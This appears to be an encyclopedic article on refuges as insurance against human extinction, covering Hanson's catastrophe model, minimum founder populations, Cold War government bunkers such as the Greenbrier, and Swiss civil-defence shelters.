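# Refuges and bunkers as insurance against human extinction

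## What a refuge must do to prevent extinction

A refuge is a place designed to keep people alive through a global catastrophe so that they can help humanity recover. Several kinds of site come close. Cold War governments dug bunkers for their leaders, Switzerland and Finland built shelters for most of their residents, companies sell places in private bunkers, and experimenters have sealed small crews into closed habitats. Seed and data vaults hold crops and records but no people. Since about 2007, a few researchers have asked whether such sites, or better ones, could work as insurance against human extinction.

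A shelter protects its users from a specific danger for a limited time, and the natural way to judge it is by lives saved for the money. A refuge does badly on that measure, because one that brings 100 people through a disaster has saved only about one person in eighty million. Its purpose is to keep enough people alive for the species to recover, and that number is tiny compared with the world's population. A war that killed 99.9 per cent of eight billion people would leave 8 million alive. A shelter programme that reduced the deaths to 99 per cent would save another 72 million people, but humanity could probably carry on with far fewer than 8 million.

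Beckstead (2015) draws the same contrast in terms of cost. Refuges look like an expensive way to save lives but might be a very cost-effective way to allow future generations to exist, so their appeal depends on how much weight one gives to people not yet born. It also depends on how often a catastrophe would bring humanity close enough to extinction for a refuge to determine whether it survives. Beckstead doubts that this is common, since many catastrophes would do too much damage for a refuge to help or too little for one to be needed, and submarine crews, isolated peoples and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection.

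### Hanson's model

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson tried to work out how likely such a near miss is. Oxford University Press published the essay in 2008 in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

The starting point is that for many kinds of disaster, large events become rarer in a regular way. The chance that an event with a severity S above some level s happens within a short period follows a power law:

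P(S > s) = k · s^(−α)

The constant k reflects how frequent this type of disaster is overall, and the exponent α describes how quickly the frequency drops as events get bigger. When α is below 1, most of the expected deaths come from the few enormous events rather than the many small ones. For deaths in wars and earthquakes, Hanson takes α = 0.41 from published estimates. A war twice as large is only 25 per cent rarer, so each doubling in size adds about 50 per cent more expected deaths than the doubling before it. Floods (1.35) and terrorist attacks (1.4) have exponents above 1, which means small events cause most of the expected deaths, and Hanson largely sets them aside.

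A power law has no upper limit, but a disaster cannot kill more people than there are. The model therefore needs a rule for converting severity S into actual deaths D in a population of size T. Hanson considers two such rules.

The first is a hard cutoff, in which deaths equal severity until everyone is dead, so D = min(S, T). (The manuscript prints D = max(T, S), but under that formula even a minor disaster would kill everyone, so the argument needs the minimum.) This rule assumes that survival depends on the strength of the disaster and hardly at all on who or where a person is. It gives roughly a one in a thousand chance per year of an event that kills everybody. It also makes near misses almost impossible. For between 1 and 100 people to remain out of eight billion, the severity must fall within a range about 100 deaths wide, which on Hanson's figures has less than one chance in a hundred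 billion per year.

The second rule is a soft cutoff:

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

For small disasters this changes nothing, since D is then almost equal to S. For very large ones the survivors thin out gradually. A disaster with S equal to the world's population, which would kill everyone under the hard rule, kills half. One ten times as strong still leaves about 730 million people. In general the number left alive, L, is close to T²/S once S is much larger than T, and substituting this into the power law gives

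P(L < s) = k′ · s^α

where k′ is a new constant. To leave fewer than 100 people out of eight billion, a disaster has to be some eighty million times as strong as one that would just kill everybody under the hard rule. Hanson puts the yearly chance of that at one in 500,000.

The soft rule makes sense only if people differ a lot in their ability to resist a disaster, because of distance, wealth, health, stockpiles or military strength. Hanson therefore concludes that refuges are worth considering only for disasters where such differences matter. For other disasters, the best option is prevention.

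Refuges help in the version of the model in which extinction is already about 500 times less likely, which is awkward for their advocates. Hanson also has little evidence for choosing between the two versions beyond an analogy with biological cases, such as bacteria under extreme shock, where survival does follow a power law. But a builder can add to the existing differences in resistance, because a refuge is an attempt to make a few people far more resistant than everyone else. Hanson's abstract recommends refuges in those terms. Whether a refuge would help then depends on whether any wall, distance or store of food could protect people from the disaster in question.

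### Working the numbers

The chance of an extinction event rises with the number of survivors humanity needs, so lowering that number reduces the risk. Halving it multiplies the rate of such events by 2^(−0.41), or about 0.75, which is the reduction of about 25 per cent that Hanson gives. Doubling the number of people who survive the disaster would reduce the rate by the same amount.

Hanson also suggests that a sperm bank, or some sturdier technology for storing and implanting genes, might cut the required population from a thousand to ten, which he equates with a fiftyfold fall in the rate of fatal events. The fiftyfold figure looks like a slip, because the same exponent gives a fall of 100^0.41, or about 6.6 times. His other estimates support the lower number. He puts the yearly chance of an event that leaves fewer than 100 people at one in 500,000, and of one that leaves nobody at less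 than one in three million, a ratio of about six for the same hundredfold difference in population.

Later estimates of the exponent are somewhat higher. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.53 for wars between states, and *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) reports 1.51 to 1.65 for wars, earthquakes and storms. Both papers give the exponent of the probability density, which is one higher than Hanson's α, so the comparable figures are 0.53 and 0.51 to 0.65.

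| α | Origin | Effect of halving the survivors needed | Effect of a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | Hanson | 25% fewer fatal events | about 7 times fewer |
| 0.53 | Clauset and colleagues | 31% fewer | about 11 times fewer |
| 0.51–0.65 | *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* | 30–36% fewer | 10 to 20 times fewer |
| 0.85 | Value that "fifty" would require | 45% fewer | 50 times fewer |

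We can learn little from this about events that kill nearly everyone. The record that Clauset and colleagues use for wars between states covers 95 conflicts from 1823 to 2003. The Second World War caused 16.6 million battle deaths, and the present world population is almost 500 times that number. They do find that wars between states carry a persistent risk of further escalation, while civil wars tend to calm down once they become very large, which is a reason to take the long tail seriously. But these findings are not data on extinction, and Hanson calls his own analysis "very crude and initial".

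Hanson speculates that only one in fifty people who survive the disaster itself would survive the social collapse that follows. If so, 100 people whom a refuge protects from hunger and looting would do as much for humanity's survival as 5,000 unprotected survivors. A site could therefore be useful even if it couldn't withstand a direct hit, provided it was isolated, defended or secret enough to keep desperate outsiders from taking its supplies.

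### How many founders

So far we have taken the required number of survivors as given. Hanson uses 100 and admits that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. This is the size of the founder population, the group from which all later humans would descend, on the assumption that its members live near each other. If survivors were scattered across the Earth with no way to meet, many thousands might be needed. One advantage of a refuge is that its occupants are already together.

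As support, Hanson says that groups of about 70 people colonised both Polynesia and the New World, and cites one genetic study for each. Neither study counted 70 people. *Testing migration patterns and estimating founding population-size in Polynesia* estimates that the Maori settlement of New Zealand began with about 70 *women*, with a range of 50 to 100. *Human Evolution in Polynesia* (Whyte, Marshall and Chambers, 2005) repeated the estimate with more DNA samples and a more realistic growth curve, and got about 190 women.

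For the peopling of the Americas, *On the Number of New World Founders* (Hey, 2005) gives an effective population size of about 70. This is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose genetic variety at the same rate as the real one. The head count is usually a good deal higher, because real groups include children, old people and adults who never have children. Later estimates vary a lot. *How strong was the bottleneck associated to the peopling of the Americas?* (Fagundes, Tagliani-Ribeiro and colleagues, 2018) estimates about 250, with an interval that extends to roughly 4,000, and lists earlier results that include one as low as 87. *A Three-Stage Colonization Model for the Peopling of the Americas* proposes 1,000 to 5,400.

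Bradshaw, Ulm and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum founding populations for the first peopling of Sahul*, convert some of these effective sizes into head counts. If the effective size is about a tenth of the head count, the smaller estimate for the Americas and the larger one for New Zealand correspond to between 700 and 4,600 founders. The one-tenth ratio is an average over many species, so the conversion is rough.

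These higher figures remove most of Hanson's evidence that seventy people are enough, but they don't show that 100 would be too few. If a founding group of 1,000 succeeded, we know that 1,000 was enough, but not whether 200 would have been. And small groups that died out left no descendants for geneticists to sample.

Bradshaw and colleagues also estimated a minimum founding population. They simulated the first settlers of Sahul, the continent that joined Australia and New Guinea when sea levels were lower, using birth and death rates from hunter-gatherer societies. The founding group needed 1,300 to 1,550 people to keep the risk of falling below 50 within 100 generations to about one in ten. Groups of about 130 arriving roughly every 70 years over seven centuries did about as well. The result is sensitive to birth and death rates, so a group with working medicine might need fewer people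 for as long as the medicine lasted.

If 1,300 replaces 100 in Hanson's formula, the yearly risk of extinction rises a little less than threefold, to about one in 175,000. This increase is small compared with the gap between the hard and soft cutoffs. But the higher number matters greatly for refuge design, because refuges would need thirteen times as many places if the people in them were the only survivors. According to Hanson, a refuge could avoid needing so many places by opening at the right moment to take in survivors from outside, or by storing genes.

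### Feeding and governing a small group

For genetic reasons alone, a refuge would need only a fairly small population. The Conversation's *Even if you were the last rhino on Earth* explains a conservation rule of thumb that a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid damage from inbreeding. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, a simulation study of Neanderthal extinction, tested starting populations from 50 to 5,000 and found that inbreeding at levels seen in modern humans threatened only the population of 50.

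The best-known low figure for a viable human population comes from work on interstellar travel. Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, simulated a 6,300-year voyage and found that 98 people were enough for every simulated crew to arrive. But crew size mattered less than the rules on reproduction. With a fixed average of two children per woman, a crew of 150 died out about a tenth of the way there, and a crew of 14,000 lasted only until around year 1300. The successful crews adjusted births to a yearly count of the population, raising the average to three children per woman when there was room and stopping new pregnancies when the ship was nearly full. They also limited who could have children with whom. So 98 people are genetically sufficient if they accept close control of their reproduction for centuries. Any government would find that control hard to maintain, especially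 in so small a group.

Small populations can also die out by chance. In *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions* (2025), Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues argue that a population needs about 2.7 children per woman to avoid this, rather than the usual replacement figure of 2.1. Their model follows the descendants of single couples, and at 2.1 children per woman, six family lines in a hundred kept growing. With fifty such couples, there would be roughly a 95 per cent chance that at least one line lasted, even if the lines never intermarried. The risk is therefore serious for a bunker with five families but much smaller for a group of a hundred people.

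A refuge also needs enough people to do the work of survival. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, ignores genetics and compares the hours of labour a Mars settlement needs with the hours its members can supply, which he puts at a little under a third of all the hours they live. Larger groups do better because everyone can share one air system or one workshop. He estimates that a settlement needs at least 110 people to supply enough labour, with half of their working time going on social activities, including raising babies and health care. He describes this figure as a rough estimate, and survivors on Earth might have less work to do, since they would presumably have breathable air and some salvage. Salotti adds that a settlement with enough workers could still collapse, for example through lost know-how, lost motivation, bureaucracy or deadly fights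 between factions. *World ships* (2020), a study of interstellar travel, describes a population of about 100 as possibly workable biologically but precarious for generations, and favours villages of around 1,000, partly on cultural grounds.

The genetic and labour estimates are both near 100 people, but this is a coincidence, and meeting one requirement does not meet the other. A hundred unrelated office workers could have enough genetic variety and still starve because they don't know how to feed themselves. Hanson thinks a group that size could not run an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one, and he doubts that stored books and machines would help much. He suggests staffing refuges with people who already live by hunting or subsistence farming, and rotating them in and out so that their skills stay fresh. He would also test the idea by leaving people isolated near a refuge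 for long periods to see whether they could return to a simple life and sustain it. The philosopher Karim Jebari later proposed a permanently staffed refuge.

### Five questions for any site

Whether a particular bunker, habitat or vault could prevent extinction comes down to the following:

1. **How many people does it hold?** A site for a few dozen can add to the survivors elsewhere, but it is a weak bet as the only source of later humans.
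2. **For how long?** Endurance is the time a site can keep its planned number of occupants alive without supplies from outside. It has to outlast the danger on the surface. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, treat surface independence as the gold standard, meaning that a refuge exchanges no air, water, food or people with the Earth's surface.
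3. **At what cost?** Cost per place is the building cost divided by the number of people the site is meant to hold. Upkeep comes on top, and for something that may have to stand ready for a century it could easily be the larger sum.
4. **Against which danger?** Hanson's model treats the severity of a disaster as settled before anyone tries to survive it. That suits a blind catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact or an epidemic. It does not suit a searching adversary, an agent that looks for survivors and changes its methods when they fail.
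5. **What fails first?** Ten years of food is worth little if the air filters last for one, or if the occupants turn on each other after six months.

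## The Greenbrier and other Cold War government bunkers

During the Cold War, several governments built bunkers to keep their leaders working through a nuclear attack, a goal known as continuity of government. Beckstead lists nine countries with such bunkers, including the United States, Russia, Britain and Canada. Some hold a thousand people or more and have their own power, filtered air and food, so they look like the closest thing to a refuge that any state has built. Most are still partly secret. The best documented is the one under the Greenbrier hotel in West Virginia, because the US government gave it up after newspapers exposed it in 1992, and its former superintendent has since described its machinery in detail.

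### A bunker for Congress

In 1955 President Eisenhower told the Department of Defense to plan for the survival of Congress in a nuclear war. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Greenbrier Bunker* (2018), the Army Corps of Engineers chose the Greenbrier hotel because it was within reach of Washington but far enough away to escape a bomb aimed at the capital. The government also knew the hotel, having used it during the Second World War to intern diplomats and then as a military hospital.

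The hotel announced a new wing in 1957, which gave the builders a cover story for excavating the bunker. HistoryNet reports that contractors poured 50,000 tons of concrete and built underground walls three to five feet thick. They finished in October 1962, just before the Cuban missile crisis. The project, later code-named Greek Island, cost $14 million.

The bunker has two levels and a floor area of 112,544 square feet (about 10,500 square metres). The museum says it lies 720 feet underground, but West Virginia Tourism says it extends 720 feet into the hillside. The Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Bunkers beyond the Beltway* puts it 64 feet below the hotel, a much more plausible depth.

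Eighteen dormitories with 60 bunks each provided 1,080 beds, which most accounts round up to 1,100. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Has Cold-War Era Hidden Bunker* gives only 800 places. At 1,100 places, the bunker cost about $13,000 per place to build, in the money of the time, and had roughly 100 square feet per occupant, including offices, corridors and machine rooms.

Upkeep probably cost at least as much again. A permanent staff of 12 to 15 maintained the bunker for three decades while posing as the hotel's television repair company. If each cost the government $30,000 a year on average, the total would be $11 million to $14 million. The government also paid the hotel's owners $50,000 to $60,000 a year in rent and kept replacing food, medicines and filters.

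### What kept it running

In PBS's *Interview with Paul Fritz Bugas*, the man who ran the site from 1970 says that people arriving would have stripped, showered off any contamination and put on fresh clothes before entering the main bunker. The bunker had a cafeteria that could feed 400 at a time, meeting halls for both chambers of Congress, and a clinic with 14 beds, an intensive care room and an operating theatre.

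Once the doors closed, the air inside would have lasted 72 hours. After that, a ventilation system would have drawn in air from outside through filters against radioactive dust, germs and chemical weapons. The bunker had no closed life support, so its occupants would have depended on the filters and the power to run the ventilation.

Three 675-kilowatt diesel generators supplied that power and drove the chillers that cooled the air. Any one of them could run the whole site. Bugas says the tanks held just over 42,000 gallons of diesel, enough for 40 to 45 days. That is about 1,000 gallons a day, roughly what one generator of that size burns near full power. Running two at once would have used up the fuel much sooner.

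Accounts of the food supply differ widely. The museum and American Heritage's *Mr. Smith Goes Underground* both say it would have lasted 60 days, which the museum specifies was for 1,000 people. American Ancestors' *A Secret Government Hideaway in the Allegheny Mountains* (2022) gives 40 days, based on the hotel's brochure, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reports up to six months. Even if the higher figures are right, the extra food would have made little difference, because the diesel would have run out first. Once the fans stopped, the occupants would have had at most about three days of air before they had to open the doors.

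The bunker's water supply was less secure than its fuel supply. Water came from a well three-quarters of a mile from the hotel, and the bunker's own tanks held 75,000 gallons. If an attack had cut off the well, the tanks would have provided about 68 gallons per person, or a gallon and a half a day for 45 days. That is enough for drinking and cooking but not much washing.

Nobody tested the Greenbrier bunker for the full planned stay. According to American Heritage, Bugas held practice runs in winter, when the hotel was nearly empty, and sealed about 150 people inside for 12 to 16 hours. A longer test would have disrupted the hotel and made people suspicious. The runs covered about a seventh of the planned 1,100 occupants for at most a sixtieth of the planned six weeks. That was enough to check whether the generators started and the doors closed, but not whether the full group could live there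 for that long.

### Built for fallout

The Greenbrier bunker could not have survived a direct hit. The museum says it could have withstood a nuclear explosion 15 to 30 miles away and protected its occupants from the fallout. Its safety from a closer strike depended on the Soviet Union not knowing where it was. When newspapers published the location, congressional leaders conceded in a joint statement that the programme had always depended on secrecy.

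Forty days was a sensible length of time to shelter from fallout. As a rule of thumb, the radiation from fresh fallout drops tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion. After two weeks it is about a thousandth of what it was at one hour, and after 40 days about one four-thousandth. Members of Congress could then have come out, at least for part of the day, and governed what was left. But the stores would have been far too small for a disaster that ruined harvests for several years.

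### The warning problem

The plan assumed that the occupants could reach the bunker. Bugas says the staff could have readied it in four to eight hours. The museum says the journey from Washington took five hours by road or one by air, and the government had improved the local airport for this purpose. According to KUNC's *The Secret Bunker Congress Never Used* (2011), the town of 3,000 people got a 7,000-foot runway.

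This timetable suited an attack by bombers, which needed hours to cross the Arctic. A missile from the Soviet Union would take about half an hour. In 1961 American planners expected their new early-warning radars to give 15 to 25 minutes' notice of a missile attack, and less as Soviet missiles improved. So by the time the bunker opened the following year, a surprise missile attack would have left too little time to reach it. Ted Gup, the reporter who exposed the bunker in the *Washington Post*, made the same argument in 1992.

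A late evacuation was clearly impossible, but Bugas thought a war would follow days or weeks of rising tension, which would give Congress time to leave while diplomats were still talking. Gup replied that leaving early was the most dangerous part of the plan. If hundreds of legislators suddenly left Washington during a crisis, the Soviet Union might conclude that the United States was about to strike, and strike first. He believes this is why Congress did not evacuate in October 1962.

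The plan also faced more ordinary obstacles. Only the congressional leadership knew about the bunker, so almost all 535 members would have learned of it on the day they had to go. Tip O'Neill, a former Speaker of the House, said he lost interest when he heard that his wife could not come. Bugas maintains that later plans made room for families.

Building a bunker closer to the people who need it shortens their journey. In 1962 defence planners proposed a command centre 3,000 to 4,000 feet below Washington that would hold either 50 or 300 people for about 30 days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Secretary of Defense in January 1964 that the president and a few advisers could reach it within the warning time of a missile attack. But they doubted that anyone inside could get out or communicate with the outside after a direct attack on the city with large weapons. They also thought it too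 small for a military command centre and advised against it. It was never built.

Another way is to have people in the bunker before anything happens. *Mount Weather*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists, describes a plan that divided senior officials into three teams. One would stay in Washington, one would move to the Mount Weather bunker in Virginia, and the third would scatter to other sites. According to the Center for Land Use Interpretation, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the government kept 75 to 100 officials underground at Mount Weather and Raven Rock, in rotations of up to three months. This resembles Hanson's idea of rotating people through a refuge, although the officials were there to replace government leaders if they were killed, not to found a population.

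### How the other bunkers compare

Mount Weather is the main civilian bunker in the US system. Construction of its tunnels lasted from 1954 to 1958 and cost about $1 billion in late-1990s dollars. It has cots for 2,000 people, but FAS says that its water tanks and sewage plant could support only 200 for up to 30 days. The Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Mount Weather Federal Bunker, Virginia* says instead that a few hundred people could live there for months.

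Both may be right, because endurance depends heavily on how many people come and how much they use. The two main water tanks hold 500,000 gallons. For 200 people over 30 days, that is 83 gallons per person per day, about what an American uses at home. At the same rate, 2,000 people would empty the tanks in three days, but on five gallons a day each they could last for 50. The tanks stand above ground, where they would be exposed in a nuclear war. The 34-ton blast door reportedly takes 10 to 15 minutes to open or close, which could use up most of the warning time before a missile attack.

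Raven Rock, in Pennsylvania, is the Pentagon's alternative command centre. It opened in the early 1950s and had cost $35 million by April 1954, before later enlargements. For much of the Cold War it had a full-time staff of 350 and space for another 2,600 people. Fort Ritchie, a nearby army post with more than 2,000 employees, supported it, so in normal times the bunker relied on a good deal of help from the surface.

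Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado housed the operations centre of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. Crews worked inside every day, so those on duty did not have to travel to reach the bunker. NORAD's *Cheyenne Mountain Complex* (2013) says planners conceived the site in the late 1950s as a defence against bombers. It became operational in 1966 and cost $142.4 million. Its 15 buildings stand on springs inside a granite cavern. The springs let the buildings move 12 inches in any direction, according to C&E Museum's *Pinetree Line Miscellaneous*.

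Route Fifty's *Computers, bodies warm up DOD's cold mountain* (1998) reports that the mountain had enough food and water to supply hundreds of people for more than a month. It also cites a government estimate that the same construction would have cost $18 billion in 1998. That figure is hard to accept as a building cost, because inflation would have raised the original sum to less than $1 billion.

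*Cheyenne Mountain Complex*, an archived encyclopedia article, says that springs inside the mountain produce more water than the base needs. Heat is harder to deal with. People, computers and generators all give it off, and a sealed cavern has no obvious way to release it, so the site uses a reservoir of 4.5 million gallons to absorb it. At an assumed heat load of one megawatt, the reservoir would warm by about 1.2°C a day, or 30°C in about 25 days, unless fresh spring water replaced some of the warm water. Even a site with ample water and diesel may therefore have to bring in cooler water or reduce its activity after a few weeks.

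The table converts the American costs to late-1990s dollars using consumer prices. The figures are rough, especially where the number of places is uncertain.

| Site | Places | Building cost | Cost per place | Endurance | Likely first limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenbrier | about 1,100 | about $80 million | about $70,000 | 40–45 days | diesel |
| Mount Weather | 2,000 | about $1 billion | about $500,000 | 30 days for 200 people | water and sewage |
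| Raven Rock | about 2,950 | over $200 million | over $70,000 | — | — |
| Cheyenne Mountain | hundreds | about $770 million | over $770,000 if it held under 1,000 | over a month | food or heat |

Britain's main site was an old stone quarry under Corsham in Wiltshire, code-named Burlington. According to *Corsham Tunnels*, a short history by the Ministry of Defence's Defence Equipment & Support, it was a possible relocation site for the government from the 1950s until 2004. At their peak, British bunkers kept about three months of food, two or three times what the American sites seem to have had. Canada's equivalent was a bunker outside Ottawa, nicknamed the Diefenbunker after Prime Minister John Diefenbaker.

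Three months is still a short time for a refuge. The planners prepared for a particular danger and expected outside help once it had passed. A longer stay would have needed much more than extra food, because the sites also depended on stored fuel, replacement filters and some way to get rid of heat.

### Officials as founders

The Greenbrier had enough places to make a respectable refuge. Its capacity of 1,100 was far more than Hanson's 100 and not far below the 1,300 that Bradshaw and colleagues estimated. The problem was its intended occupants, who would have been members of Congress and their staff.

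The builders of the Greenbrier bunker expected mostly men. A contractor quoted by the museum had just installed 110 urinals, and TravelAwaits reports that the bunker had one small dormitory for women. Mount Weather also started out as an all-male facility, according to Beckstead. Age was another problem, since Bugas says planners assumed that most members of Congress were older and had grown-up children.

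A standard formula from population genetics shows how much this matters. If a group has M men and W women who can have children, its effective population size is approximately

Nₑ = 4MW / (M + W)

Suppose the women's dormitory held 60, like the others, and everyone in the bunker was young enough to have children. With 1,020 men and 60 women, the effective size would be about 227. If only ten of the women could have children, it would drop to about 40, below the conservationists' minimum of 50. The number of births would be an even tighter limit, since 60 women with an average of 2.7 children each would produce 162 children, and the population would shrink by about 85 per cent in a generation.

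The later plan to admit families would have changed this. Bugas says that a pressurised area next to the bunker had room for 1,400 dependants, meaning a husband or wife and perhaps one or two children per member. If all 535 members had brought a spouse, that would have left places for 865 children. The bunker would then have held about 2,500 people, including many more women and a generation yet to have children. The plan was meant to get legislators to come, but it would also have made the site much more like a refuge. Food for 1,000 people for 60 days would last 2,500 people only 24 days, so the families would have needed extra stores.

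Even then, the occupants would have been politicians, their staff and their relatives. They had the records and studios they needed to pass laws and address the nation, but little reason to know how to grow food without fuel or machinery. This was reasonable given the designers' assumption that millions of Americans would still be alive outside. But depth and a large number of beds are not enough to make a government bunker insurance against extinction.

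### New work under the White House

Governments still maintain and plan such sites. NORAD keeps Cheyenne Mountain as an alternative operations centre. President Trump is building a ballroom at the White House, and the plans include rebuilding an underground bunker, according to *What We Know About the ‘Massive’ Military Complex* in *Time* (Lee, 2026). By June 2026, Congress was arguing over $1 billion in security funding, which Senate Democrats wanted to block (McIntyre, 2026, *Ballroom, bunker, or boondoggle?*).

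The administration has used the bunker to defend the whole project in court. According to *The White House Already Has a Secret Nuclear Bunker* (Sellers, 2026), a newsletter critical of the plan, Trump's adviser Stephen Miller told the Supreme Court that the bunker would serve continuity of government by letting the president and senior officials work from a protected site during an attack.

The Washington Post's *Secret White House bunker undercuts Trump’s ballroom lawsuit, ex-officials say* (2026) describes a "nuclear-proof" bunker at the White House that the government built in secret after the attacks of 2001. Ranked News' *White House secret bunker undermines Trump’s security case for $600m ballroom* (2026), a summary of the *Post*'s reporting, says the bunker is 60 feet below street level and has its own air system and food for a month.

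The president can reach a bunker under the White House by lift, which largely solves the warning problem. But the bunker sits beneath one of the most obvious targets in the world, at about the same depth as the Greenbrier bunker, which could not have survived a direct hit. Better materials may make it somewhat stronger than the Greenbrier. Still, the Joint Chiefs had doubts about escape and communications even for a centre more than fifty times as deep, so "nuclear-proof" probably doesn't cover a large weapon aimed straight at the building. Its food would last a month, no longer than Cheyenne Mountain's supply in 1998.

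## Shelters for whole populations in Switzerland and Finland

The American government bunkers had room for at most a few thousand people each. Switzerland and Finland set out to protect nearly everyone by putting plain concrete shelters under homes, schools and offices. Most people there live within walking distance of a shelter place, so they avoid the long journey that undermined the Greenbrier plan. The shelters are also cheap because they offer little beyond a strong room and filtered air, but this limits how long people can stay in them.

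### Build or pay

The Swiss programme dates from a federal law of 4 October 1963. Owners of new homes had to build shelters, and municipalities had to provide public ones where private shelters fell short. According to *Shelters for the population*, a guide from the Federal Office for Civil Protection (BABS), Switzerland now has around 370,000 shelters, with enough places in principle for every resident. Swissinfo's *Switzerland trying to keep nuclear shelters up and running* puts the total at over nine million places, an average of about 24 per shelter. Coverage varies by canton. Bern has places for 107 per cent of its residents, while Geneva has places for only 76 per cent.

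In 2012 the Swiss government relaxed the rules, so that in most cases only larger buildings needed a shelter. The usual threshold is 38 rooms, or 25 shelter places. An owner who doesn't build a shelter pays a fee for each missing place, and the cantons spend the money on public shelters and renovation. Before the change the fee was 1,500 francs, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article reposted by the forum user Feuer Frei! (2011). The government cut it to between 400 and 800 francs, then raised it to 1,400 francs under rules that took effect on 1 January 2026.

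VBS's *Änderung der Zivilschutzverordnung (Schutzbauten)* (2025), the defence ministry's explanation of the new rules, shows how the 1,400 francs was calculated. Engineers priced shelters for 25 to 200 people and found that they cost on average 1,400 francs more per place than ordinary cellars of the same floor area. That is well under a fiftieth of the Greenbrier's cost per place after inflation, but the comparison makes the Swiss shelters look cheaper than they are. The Swiss figure leaves out the cost of an ordinary cellar, because a house needs foundations and often a cellar anyway, while the Greenbrier figure covers the whole building and its machinery.

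Nine million places at 1,400 francs each come to 12.6 billion francs. This is consistent with the Swiss government's estimate, in a consultation paper on the website Demokratis, that replacing all the country's protective structures would cost over 12 billion.

### Inside a standard shelter

A typical private shelter is a basement room for between five and fifty people. The floor, walls, ceiling and blast door are reinforced concrete. The door weighs about 500 kilograms, according to the Swiss National Museum's *Shelters a Swiss phenomenon* (2022). An emergency exit or escape tunnel lets people out if the building collapses onto the entrance.

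Air enters through a blast valve, which closes when a pressure wave hits it. A pre-filter catches dust, and a gas filter removes chemical, biological and radioactive contamination. The blower that moves the air also keeps the pressure indoors higher than outdoors, so air leaks outward through any gap. Stale air leaves through another valve at the entrance. If the electricity fails, the occupants can turn the blower with a hand crank. Larger shelters add airlocks, and the largest have a kitchen and a water supply.

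Each person gets at least one square metre, about a ninth of the space per person at the Greenbrier. Since 1987 the required equipment has been bunk beds and dry toilets. Occupants may not cook on gas or alcohol stoves, which would use up oxygen and fill the room with steam.

*Sonnenberg bunker is drawing attention due to the war in Ukraine* (Herzog, 2022) reports that the shelters should reduce radiation by a factor of 500. The original standard for blast resistance was probably to survive a 12-kiloton explosion, a little smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, at 700 metres. At that distance, the explosion would raise the air pressure by roughly one atmosphere, which a strong basement can withstand. The *Wall Street Journal* article gives the figure as 12 megatons, and Beckstead repeats this, but a shelter 700 metres from an explosion that large would be inside the fireball.

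### Forty-year-old parts

The concrete shell of a Swiss shelter should last 80 to 100 years, but the Swiss defence department (VBS) puts the service life of most other parts at only 40. Many blowers, gas filters and rubber seals have reached that age. An inspector can't tell whether a sealed gas filter still works by looking at it or by running the blower briefly. A shelter could therefore pass its inspection, held at least every ten years, and still fail to protect its occupants.

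Under the new rules, once an inspection finds that a shelter is at least 40 years old, the canton has five years to ensure that its old parts are replaced. Inspections can be ten years apart, so the whole process may take 15 years. The amount of work is unknown because BABS has no reliable figures on the shelters' age or condition. Many public shelters still have no beds or toilets.

The cantons held about 880 million francs in fees at the end of 2022, which is less than 100 francs for each existing place, or enough to build about 630,000 new ones. Several cantons had charged less than the law allowed or spent some of the money on other things. Reuters' *Switzerland plans revamp of Cold War-era nuclear bunker network* describes a further 220 million francs as an upgrade of old structures. VBS says this money is for about 200 command posts and standby sites for civil defence crews, so it will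 not help much with shelters for the population.

The smallest shelters are in the worst position, as Swissinfo reports that about 100,000 single-home shelters depend on ventilation units that are no longer made, and that an official plan proposed abolishing private shelters with fewer than seven places. BABS now says it has no plans to abolish them altogether and that owners and officials should decide case by case. The single-home shelters make up more than a quarter of all shelters, but at six places each they would hold only about 600,000 people, so losing them would have a limited effect on total capacity.

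In peacetime, owners use their shelters as wine cellars, workshops or storerooms. After an official order, they have five days to clear and equip them, which can be too long in an emergency. The shelters were not ready when a chemical warehouse caught fire at Schweizerhalle, near Basel, in 1986. In a surprise attack, an uncleared shelter would still offer some protection, but it might have no beds or toilets, and stored belongings might block the ventilation blower.

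### The Sonnenberg exercise

The biggest test of the Swiss system took place in Lucerne, where the city had turned a motorway tunnel into a shelter. In the 1960s, parts of the city had too few shelter places, and engineers were planning a motorway through the Sonnenberg hill. A specialist advised that the tunnel would make an ideal shelter because it would have deep rock overhead and suitable ventilation. According to Stadt Luzern's *Redimensionierung, Umnutzung und Rückbau der Grossschutzraumanlage „Sonnenbergtunnel“* (2005), 53.8 per cent of voters approved the scheme in 1969.

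The shelter opened in 1976 with 20,000 places, enough for a third of the city. The trade magazine Tunnels and Tunnelling put its cost at $32.5 million, which is about $1,600 per place. Each of the two tubes would have held 10,000 people in sections of 64, behind concrete doors 1.5 metres thick. A seven-storey building in a cavern beside the tunnel's ventilation centre housed an emergency hospital and workspace for 700 civil defence staff. Diesel generators had fuel for two weeks.

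In 1987 the civil defence service tried to set up 10,000 bunks in one of the tubes within a week. Herzog reports that the equipment trolleys got stuck in the corridors. Worse, one of the four concrete doors would not close properly. Stuck trolleys cause delays that crews could learn to avoid, but a tube with a gap at one end cannot keep out blast or gas.

The city first cut the official capacity to 17,000. By the late 1990s it faced about 10 million francs in repairs and 250,000 francs a year in upkeep. It decided to give up the tubes and turn the cavern into an ordinary public shelter for 2,000 people. The conversion cost 4.99 million francs, including the dismantling of old equipment, or about 2,500 francs per place, compared with about 600 for repairing the tunnel. But crews could prepare the smaller shelter in 24 hours without closing a motorway. On paper the change left Lucerne nearly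 4,000 places short.

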